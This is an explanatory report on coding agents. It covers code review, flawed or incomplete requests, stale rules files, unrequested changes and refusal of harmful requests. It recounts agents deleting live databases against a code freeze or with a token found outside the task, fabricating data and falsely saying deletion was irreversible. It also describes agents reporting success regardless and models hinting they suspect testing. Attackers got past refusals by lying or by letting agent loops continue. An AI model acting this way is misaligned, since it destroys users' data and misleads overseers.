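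*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%, because people still have to do the rest of the work.

The researchers infer from this pattern that people are the bottleneck, but they didn't watch anyone review code. Releases might lag behind for other reasons. For example, a project that publishes a new version every month will still publish 12 a year, however much code goes into each. The study also measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so its results fit equally well with careful reviewers rejecting a lot of bad code and with good code waiting for review because everyone is busy.

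### Changes that nobody reviews

How often changes to public repositories have a recorded human review depends heavily on whose work a study counts. In AIDev, fewer than a quarter of the agents' pull requests to popular projects had a formal review from anyone other than the author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives much higher rates for 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests there that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower.

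That gap disappears when each contributor is given equal weight, which suggests that it comes from a few very busy people. If one developer opens 900 pull requests with agents and colleagues review 20% of them, while nine others open 100 between them and colleagues review 80% of each developer's, the review rate is 26% across all pull requests but 74% when averaged over the ten developers. The higher figure fairly describes how most of the team works, but most of the code that users run was not reviewed.

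The share of work reviewed by colleagues fell below 30% for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests they run many agents at once. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of this group's work in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so agents can't account for all of the difference. The study also counts work as human when developers leave no trace of the AI they used, which makes its comparison of AI and non-AI work less accurate.

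*On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in its open-source sample closed without an explicit review. Some of those will have been rejected or abandoned, and maintainers may have read others carefully and merged them without commenting, so the finding doesn't show how much code projects merged unread. More worryingly, AI-assisted changes from contributors who had written little of the project's existing code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though one would expect newcomers' changes to need more checking, with or without AI. The study found the opposite pattern for work that people did without AI.

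### When another model does the reviewing

AI tools now review a lot of the code that people don't. Copilot performs more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and more than 12,000 organisations have it review every pull request automatically. It makes suggestions that GitHub considers actionable in 71% of its reviews, averaging about five comments per review, and leaves no comments in the other 29%.

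These figures don't show how many faults Copilot finds. GitHub tests Copilot on code with known problems but doesn't publish the share it catches. GitHub also tracks whether developers give a comment a thumbs-up and whether they resolve the problem before merging. These measures can reveal useless comments but not faults that Copilot didn't flag. When Copilot leaves no comment, the developer can't tell whether the change is clean or Copilot missed a fault.

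He et al. write that automated reviewers "are only beginning to be evaluated", even though the company they studied already used them on 84% of its pull requests. In the Bun port, two reviewing agents let through the temporary value that limited how many long file names Bun could store.

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the code. The same is true of any two checks. Suppose each of two checks misses a share *m* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. Together they miss

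*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. If they always miss the same faults, 20% get past both, because the second check catches nothing new.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that the commands a model misses are also harder for people to catch. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 out of 116). Two models trained on much the same code and text probably have more in common than a model and a person do, though these results don't test that.

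To make the checks more independent, Sumner kept the writer's reasoning from the reviewing agents, and auto mode withholds the agent's explanations for a similar reason. A team can also use a model from another company, but that doesn't help when both models lack the same fact. An agent that reviews the time-zone change with only the five-word request and the repository is no more likely than the writer to know that two people on the team insist on "Europe/Madrid". GitHub has Copilot read linked bug reports and pull requests to catch code that looks reasonable but doesn't meet the project's requirements, which will help in companies where someone wrote those requirements down.

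### Amazon's outages

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, went down. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had caused the 13-hour outage, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon disputed this, calling it "user error, not AI error". By default, its coding tool, Kiro, asks for authorisation before acting, but the employee using it had broader permissions than expected.

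In its published reply, Amazon said the failure affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had contacted it about it. Amazon also began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had acknowledged another incident. Amazon calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", which leaves open whether one happened elsewhere in the company.

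The following March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that this reference was gone before managers were due to meet about the outages. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged in a note to staff that Amazon hadn't fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

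The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, says Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a wider 90-day "code safety reset" that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site.

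Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error do more damage than they should have. Fortune (2026) notes that when customers couldn't check out, Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", which doesn't show who or what wrote the code.

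Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the incident reports. In Amazon's version, a person between the AI tool and the live site acted on the bad advice, which is hardly reassuring about human review. If the newspaper is right, AI-assisted changes caused serious trouble despite whatever review Amazon already had.

A senior engineer would have caught the wiki mistake only by checking where the advice came from and knowing that the page was out of date. Someone with years at the company is more likely to know that. But requiring sign-off on every AI-assisted change would send a lot of code to a few people, and at the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers under that kind of pressure mostly approved more changes without comment.

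### Measuring what reviewers catch

The most direct test would be to plant known faults in ordinary pull requests and record who finds them. A company could assign each change at random to a person, an AI reviewer or both, and remove any remaining faults before merging. The test would need to include both small changes and ones that cover 20 files, because a reviewer who catches nearly everything in a small change may skim a large one. It would also need to count false alarms, since a reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting every change.

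Researchers could test permission prompts in a similar way by asking developers to approve dangerous commands at random points while they work on their own projects. The software would block any dangerous command the developer approved. Because the timing would be random, researchers could compare people who had seen five prompts with people who had seen 50 without worrying that the second group was simply faster to click.

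Since April 2026, GitHub's Copilot usage metrics have let companies distinguish developers who respond to Copilot's code reviews from those who only receive them (*Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users*, 2026). A company could compare the faults later found in each group's code, though the developers who respond may be more careful in general.

To find out what human review adds, a company could randomly choose which low-risk changes skip it, then track the faults in every change for a year. If the company normally has to undo 2% of its changes, it would need about 3,800 changes with human review and 3,800 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. The company that He and colleagues studied opened about 7,000 pull requests in an average month, so a large software business could collect enough changes in a few weeks. The result would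 apply only to low-risk work, because a sensible company would not randomly skip review of riskier changes, such as those to its payment system.

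## What happens when the instruction is mistaken or incomplete?

If a developer's request is wrong, a reviewer who only compares the agent's change with the request may not notice the error. Developers acting in good faith sometimes leave out a detail, and the agent guesses. They also ask for things based on a false belief, such as a fix for a bug that a colleague fixed last week, or let a rules file go out of date. Sometimes the request is fine, but the agent does more than the developer asked.

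### How one guess spreads

The developer who typed "store each customer's time zone" didn't say how to store it. Suppose the agent stores it as a number of hours from Greenwich. It adds a numeric field to the data model, writes a migration that adds a numeric column, makes the interface accept a number, and puts a list from −12 to +14 on the form. Its tests save a customer with the value 1 and check that 1 comes back. All five parts are consistent, and every test passes. Reminders arrive at the right hour until the clocks change in Madrid at the end of March, when customers there start getting them an hour late because the stored number stays the same.

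The same mistake would have been easier to spot in a single function. If the rest of the project already stored "Europe/Madrid", a new function that returned a number would probably have crashed something or failed a test. When an agent writes every part, they all share the mistake, so there is no mismatch to expose it. Repairing it later also takes more than changing the column. A stored 1 could mean Madrid in winter or Lagos all year round, so the company might have to ask its customers again.

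*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) found a similar problem when an agent worked in software for running a business. The system returned an error if the agent's code named a field that didn't exist, but not if the agent's choices broke company policy. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded.

Later work builds on the mistake. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of 20 requests from the histories of real repositories. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains. Once someone had verified the agents' code, it was nearly as good to build on as human code, so the damage came mainly from mistakes the agents hadn't noticed. Asking agents to review the work helped little, because they could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. Telling them that something was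 wrong recovered part of the loss, while a fresh start without that information didn't.

However, misunderstood requests are not the main source of agents' errors. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checked the claims agents made as they worked. Only 5.5% of their claims about what the task required were wrong, compared with 13.5% of claims about the existing code and 14.7% of claims about how a fix would work. This is reassuring for developers who write good requests, but less so when the request itself is flawed, because an agent can understand it correctly and still produce the wrong code.

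### When the request leaves something out

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to shorten the descriptions of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified into vague summaries. Agents then worked with the full description, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user. In the third condition, they had to question the user, who knew the full description.

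Letting the models ask a simulated user questions improved results by up to 74% over the summary alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it achieved with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The summaries gave less detail than most real requests, because people who write vague bug reports still tend to paste in an error message or some code. The simulated user was also probably more cooperative than a busy colleague.

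The agents almost never asked questions without being prompted to. In a second experiment, the researchers gave each agent either the full description or the summary and told it that it could ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about only 18%, and it asked needlessly about 3% of the full descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, no matter how strongly the prompt encouraged it.

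Newer models also do much better when they ask. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent questioned a simulated client and then wrote the software without further help. For two models, the researchers compared this with no questions at all and with complete requirements from the start:

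| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of tasks after asking questions. The scores without questions are probably too low, because some of the missing details concerned how the tests would run the program and what output they expected, and a client might have been happy with software that failed those tests. Even when the client had fully explained the requirements, agents gave wrong answers about 2.8–6.4% of them, depending on the model.

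SWE-Clar's agents had instructions to clarify important details. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, left agents more freedom to decide whether to ask. They took SWE-Bench Pro problems and withheld three to five pieces of essential information from each. Agents could ask for help at any time, but the simulated person answered only questions about information that was actually missing. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the software tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, and 9.4% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 67.3% to 1.3%.

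Those falls make the agents look worse at noticing gaps than they were, because a task was nearly impossible to pass without closing every gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the four models at finding gaps in these tasks, found 36% of them. If it had an independent 36% chance of finding each gap, it would find all the gaps in a four-gap task less than 2% of the time. Still, an agent that finds only about a third of the gaps would need close supervision.

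### When the request is wrong

An agent can sometimes discover that a request rests on a mistake. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real reports of bugs that had already been fixed in the code. The agents could run the program and read the project's history, in which the fix was the latest change. They should have left the code alone, apart perhaps from tests and documentation, but they edited it in 35–65% of cases, depending on the model. Agents often didn't try to reproduce the bug, and some edited the code even after realising that the bug was gone.

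The study counts any change to working code as a failure, even a harmless one, so it doesn't show how often agents broke something. But someone still has to review and maintain those changes, and old or duplicate bug reports are common.

Telling agents to reproduce the bug first made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to edit. It helped considerably to add that they could leave the code alone if the bug was gone. The researchers then tried the same instruction on 150 problems where a weaker model's fix had failed, so the code still needed work.

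| Model and instruction | Left alone when already fixed (correct) | Left alone when still broken (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told it could abstain | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told it could abstain | 88.5% | 93.6% |

A good agent would have a high number in the first column and a low one in the second, but both models left broken code alone at least as often as working code. The columns aren't strictly comparable because they cover different sets of problems. Still, the instruction seems to have made agents less likely to edit without making them better at judging whether they should. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because models mostly practise on tasks that need a change.

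Other instructions to think before editing have done no better. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested prompting agents about their interpretation of a task before they changed any code. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.

A request can also wrongly imply that code needs more work. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask Codex and Claude Code to improve the structure of 60 programs ten times in a row, without naming a specific problem. Most of the programs were already short and clean, and nearly all the measurable improvement came in the first round. Yet the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. Some stopped and explained that the code needed no more work, then resumed editing when the developer asked again.

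The researchers deliberately made this user difficult, and an agent might reasonably assume that someone who asks ten times wants something. In 61% of the rounds where agents did stop, they asked for a more specific goal, which was probably the best response.

None of these tests covers the developer who asks for time zones "as a number of hours from Greenwich". An agent can run a program to find out whether a bug still exists, but it can't find out by running a command that a workable design will give wrong times after the clocks change in March. The agent has to know about daylight saving time, connect it with the request and be willing to object. Asking the developer to confirm the request wouldn't be enough, because she believes it is right.

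### When the standing rules are out of date

Developers rarely revisit their rules files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed since being added. Meanwhile, the code around them keeps changing.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated rules file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each, without mentioning conventions. The agents followed the rules file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%.

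Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the outdated file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 of its runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those. Every other run passed the tests, including all 80 with Claude Code, so a team that relied on tests would usually have missed the problem.

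The researchers attribute this to how agents rank what they read. The harness presents the rules file as an instruction, but it presents the code as the result of opening a file, which models learn to treat as information. That ranking helps protect agents from commands hidden in ordinary files.

Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions reversed the result. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code when the documentation conflicted with it, and to report the conflict. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and every run passed the tests.

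That sentence works only if the code is right, as it was in all 40 projects. Suppose the booking company realises that using hours from Greenwich was a mistake and adds a rule requiring place names, but hasn't yet changed the old code. An agent with the extra sentence would copy the old mistake into every new feature. The second half of the sentence is safer advice, since a person who reads about the conflict can decide whether the rule or the code is out of date.

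Even correct rules files seem to improve agents' success rates less than their popularity suggests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 438 Python tasks. Files the agents generated themselves slightly lowered success rates and raised costs by 20–23%. On the 138 tasks from projects whose developers maintained a rules file, using that file raised success by 2.4% on average and cost by up to 19%. Neither change in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

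The agents followed the instructions. They used one Python package manager an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost. General descriptions of the repository didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites contrary evidence on cost from a study that found efficiency gains for Codex agents but didn't control for how the file reached the agent. The results may also depend on what the files contained. A note that spares the agent a long search could easily save more work than it adds, while a description of every folder gives the agent more to read.

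Success on these tests is also a poor measure of how well rules files serve their purpose. The line about storing place names wouldn't help an agent pass a test that accepts any format, but it would prevent the mistake in March. The best-supported advice is therefore to write down the few things an agent couldn't learn from the code, and to update them when they change.

### When the agent does more than it was asked

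*Wink* (2026) reviewed hundreds of sessions that users of one company's code editor had marked with a "dislike". Unrequested changes were common enough to get their own category. Sometimes the user notices in time. In one conversation from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, a user asked for an edit to a project's introductory text file. The agent began running installation commands, and the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

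*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) used tests designed to catch agents overstepping limits on the code, files or systems they should touch. Agents often did so while still appearing to finish the task. Their most common fault was acting before they had read or properly understood the files the task depended on. This happened in 22–33% of code-writing cases and far more often in some tests involving files and system commands. Results depended on the design of the agent's tools as well as the model.

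Most unrequested changes are a nuisance that a developer can undo. Two incidents show what can happen when the agent also has access to a live database.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. In July 2025 he spent nine days building a web application with an agent from Replit, a service for writing and running software. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a repost of an English-language report, says he had asked for a front end, the part that users see, for a database of business contacts. He then declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to show him every proposed change before making it.

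Lemkin had built the application and its database inside Replit, and the agent could alter the live data. It deleted the database, which held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. Lemkin said the agent also fabricated reports and user data, and told him he couldn't recover the deleted data.

This last claim was false. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that could reverse database changes. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and got his data back.

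Lemkin asked how anyone could use the product for live software "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated test databases from live ones. When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent wrote an apology that called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". This apology, widely quoted in news reports, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will write a plausible explanation when asked for one, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

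Lemkin's instruction was neither vague nor mistaken. In the same series of posts, he complained that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes", so he already had reason to doubt that another one would work. The freeze was only a request made in the conversation, and the agent could still delete the database.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on X on 25 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, writes that Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups the previous afternoon with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them.

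VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when some login details didn't match. Nobody had asked it to touch live data, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task.

According to a summary on bubbles.town, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The token also allowed its holder to delete live storage, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the database, so the deletion, which took nine seconds, erased both.

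PocketOS got its data back. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore it within an hour of joining the public discussion. Crane's timeline of the incident covers 30 hours, and his customers still had to run their businesses during that time.

Crane blamed Cursor's agent, Railway and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that PocketOS hadn't realised the token gave that much access. It also advises caution about the details, because some come from the agent's own explanation. The agent did delete the database, but its reasons for doing so are uncertain.

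The developer's request was no more incomplete than any other, since people who ask for a login problem to be fixed don't also say not to delete the company's data. An experienced engineer who found a powerful token in an unrelated file would have asked before using it.

### How often should an agent ask?

Asking the user one question would have saved PocketOS's database. But an agent that asked about every login problem would annoy its user, who might well turn the questions off.

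*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) proposes that an agent should weigh the expected benefit of each action against the disruption to the developer, and say nothing when the interruption isn't worth it. In a simple version, a question is worthwhile if *p* × *r* is greater than *q*, where *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *r* is the time needed to fix a wrong guess, and *q* is the time the question takes.

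Suppose a developer needs two minutes to answer a question and another ten to regain her concentration, while storing time zones in the wrong format would waste three hours. The agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 12/180, or about 7%. It could guess the order of the list on the form, which takes a minute to change. Before deleting a storage volume, it should ask even if it is almost certain its guess is right.

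How often an agent should ask for clarification also depends on how many requests are incomplete. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with one prompt failed to ask about only 9% of the vague summaries, but it also asked needlessly about 24% of the full descriptions. If 100 of every 1,000 real requests lacked something important, an agent with those rates would ask about 91 of them and about 216 of the 900 complete requests. At Claude Sonnet 4's best rates, it would ask about 82 incomplete requests and 27 complete ones. Most developers would surely prefer the second agent, although it would miss about nine more incomplete requests.

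Needless questions could also make people careless about the important ones. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after dozens of permission prompts, though the experiment didn't test whether an agent's questions have the same effect.

Several researchers therefore want agents to ask better questions, not just more of them. *ClarEval* (2026) argues that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change the code, and was better than Claude Code's usual method at finding the necessary ones.

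How much missing information helps can also depend on when the agent receives it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points while agents worked. On one set of tasks that required several software tools, agents that weren't given the goal succeeded within three attempts 40% of the time. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but supplying it halfway through raised it to only 44%. When the missing information was a rule for a coding task, supplying it late still helped, although that result comes from a small number of tasks.

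Those results favour asking everything at the start, which also lets the developer answer several questions in one interruption. But at that point the agent doesn't yet know what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from exploring a set of database tasks, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. In the time-zone example, the agent might think to ask about the format only after finding two different ones in the code.

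A sensible compromise is for the agent to read the relevant code first, then ask its questions before editing anything. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 explored first and asked about four questions per task, learning nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder, which started asking immediately and needed six. If a gap appears later, the agent can sometimes continue with an unrelated part of the job while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this choice to work out when having other work to do strengthens the case for asking early.

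### Testing agents on real requests

How much an agent should question its instructions depends on how often developers' requests are wrong or incomplete. Most of the experiments described here created the problem on purpose, by deleting details, fixing the bug in advance or writing a rules file that contradicted the code, so they show how agents respond to bad instructions but not how often agents receive them.

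A company could begin testing agents with a random sample of its developers' requests. Before any agent started work, engineers who knew the project would mark which requests lacked something important, rested on a false belief or conflicted with a rule. The sample would have to include good requests, so that an agent couldn't score well by objecting to everything.

The company could then randomly assign requests to agents that asked questions freely, asked only when a wrong guess would create a lot of extra work, or never asked. The developers who wrote the requests would answer the questions, with their usual impatience and gaps in knowledge. The company would add up the time they spent answering, reviewing and correcting, and would follow the code for at least a year to include both daylight saving changes.

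## Do assistants refuse harmful requests from their own users?

A clarifying question helps when a developer has forgotten to mention something. It helps much less when someone wants to steal passwords, because that person leaves things out on purpose and can lie when the agent asks. In that case, either the agent has to refuse or the company that provides it has to notice what the account is doing.

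### Why refusal is harder in a repository

When someone asks in a chat for a program that secretly records what another person types, the request mostly reveals their harmful intent. That intent is harder to see in a repository, where the same program is a collection of smaller parts that read input, compress files and send data to a server. The booking website in the time-zone example does all of these things too. If a model judges each part separately, it can't refuse the attacker's parts without refusing the honest developer's just as often.

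Existing code can also reveal a purpose that the request doesn't state. "Finish the missing function" sounds harmless, and only the other files show whether the function will send reminders or lock a stranger's files for ransom. In principle this should help the agent, which has more evidence than a chatbot would. But it has to read those files and draw the right conclusion while also trying to complete the task.

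Lawful security work makes the decision even harder because it often uses the same programs as an attack. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The owner's permission separates a tester from a criminal, and that permission usually isn't in the code.

Models may also be more willing to write harmful code than to explain harmful topics. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) tested 13 coding models, which almost always refused to explain harmful topics but refused matching requests for working code 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points less often. The researchers used their own unpublished test, so this result is only suggestive.

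### An empty folder, one file and many files

An early benchmark for coding agents, *RedCode* (2024), had 160 requests to write malware and 4,050 to run risky code. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, went further by varying how much code the agent started with. Their benchmark, JAWS-Bench, has three conditions:

- an empty folder and a written request for a malicious program (182 requests);
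- one malicious file with a piece missing (100 files);
- a malicious project spread over several files, with one function removed (180 projects).

The researchers used a language model to judge whether the agent had complied and whether the result was harmful. When they judged a sample of 100 results themselves, their answers differed from the model's in only three cases. A second agent then tried to run the harmful code in an isolated environment.

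These are the averages for the six models that the researchers list under all three conditions, as shares of all requests:

| Starting point | Agent complied | Result was harmful | Harmful code ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 56% | 54% | 28% |
| One file | 78% | 71% | 4% |
| Several files | 84% | 74% | 31% |

Saha and colleagues' own averages for the empty folder are 61%, 58% and 27%, but these appear to include a seventh, smaller model that is missing from the other two rows.

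The models that complied least often with harmful requests in an empty folder changed the most when they had several files to work from. The compliance rate rose from 33% to 97% for GPT-4.1 and from 24% to 65% for OpenAI's o1. The share of requests that produced running malware barely rose on average, but it rose from 19% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and fell from 41% to 23% for Mistral Large.

The 4% in the middle row mostly reflects technical failures rather than caution. In about half of the single-file runs, the agent's editing tool failed at least once to find the gap it was supposed to fill, and many of the results didn't fit the rest of the file.

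The conditions differ in how much help the user needs, as well as in the number of files. Someone who already has a malicious project with one function missing needs far less help than someone with an empty folder, so the percentages may overstate the harm added by compliance in the third condition. A program that runs without errors in a test environment might still fail against a real target.

Saha and colleagues also compared models working inside agents with the same models working alone, using openly malicious requests and an empty folder. They report that models produced harmful results 1.6 times as often inside an agent, a figure that averages seven ratios. Averaging the rates themselves gives a smaller increase, from 31% to 45%. In the logs, models first refused, but the agent loop continued automatically and the models complied in a later step. A harness that treated a refusal as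 final might avoid much of this.

GPT-4.1 was the exception, falling from 34% to 15%. This was partly because it often responded with clarifying questions instead of code, and nobody was there to answer them.

All seven models are now old: GPT-4.1, o1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Mistral Large and two versions of Llama 3. In a side test, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the newer GPT-5.1-codex-mini, which complied with 41% of the empty-folder requests and produced harmful code for 28%. No Claude model was tested, so JAWS-Bench provides better evidence that surrounding code can weaken a refusal than it does about how often today's products refuse.

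The researchers tested one simple defence, telling agents to check both the request and the project for possible harm before starting, and to refuse if they found any. On the multi-file projects, this cut compliance by roughly 19 to 43 points for four of the five models, but made almost no difference for Qwen3. Every one of those projects was malicious, so the experiment didn't measure how much legitimate work the same instruction would have blocked.

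### Refusals in Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic measures how often its models comply with malicious requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. It tests them in Claude Code or a similar setting, using malicious tasks, harmless tasks and "dual-use" tasks, which could serve either purpose. It summarises the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

*Claude Code*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 96.72% of malicious requests and completed 92.75% of dual-use and harmless tasks. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94% and completed 97.47%. Sonnet's prompt included an extra reminder that Mythos Preview's didn't, so the models alone may not explain the differences.

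A model that refuses more malicious requests may also complete fewer legitimate ones. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 security requests are malicious. At these rates, Mythos Preview would refuse nine or ten of them and Sonnet 4.6 about eight. But Mythos Preview would also fail to complete about 720 legitimate requests, compared with about 250 for Sonnet 4.6. Not all of those failures would be refusals. Whether stopping one or two more attackers justifies frustrating several hundred more honest users depends on how much damage the attackers could do with the help.

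Some later models refuse more requests and others refuse fewer. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, that model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but also refused malicious requests least often.

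Anthropic ran the Opus 5.5 test without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the model's refusal rate alone doesn't show how often a harmful request would get through in production.

Mythos Preview's roughly 3% of unrefused requests can't be compared directly with the 84% compliance in JAWS-Bench, because the requests, the harness and the definition of a refusal all differ. Even the same model will refuse crude requests more often than subtle ones. Newer models may well be much better, but the gap between these two figures doesn't establish that, or that the problem is nearly solved.

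Young and Moody reviewed 13 public collections of malicious coding requests, including JAWS-Bench, and concluded that their refusal rates measure different things. The collections contain between 100 and 12,662 requests each. None reports a statistic, such as Fleiss' kappa, for how far judges agree beyond chance on what counts as a refusal.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

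### The espionage campaign of 2025

A real attack gives some idea of what happens outside tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

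The attackers lied about who they were and what the work was for, and their software gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Monitoring, not refusal, eventually stopped the campaign. The sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. A company can look for patterns across thousands of requests, while a model working on one small task may not detect anything wrong with it.

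Some outside security researchers doubted Anthropic's account because it offered little they could check. It names no victims and omits technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that would help other companies look for the same intruders. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, since one decision to break into a network matters more than a thousand routine scans. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

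Anthropic, which sells AI, also used the report to recommend AI for defending computer systems. But it had to admit that criminals had got past its safeguards, which makes the basic story easier to believe.

Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* describes a smaller case from 2026, in which the security company Gambit found 28 conversations between a ransomware gang and Cursor's agent on a server the gang had left open. Reuters read parts of the logs and identified six of the victims. The agent refused several times and called the requests malicious or illegal, but the hackers got it to continue by lying about their purpose, according to Mediasat's *Хакеры использовали ИИ-агента Cursor от SpaceX, чтобы взломать семь компаний* (2026).

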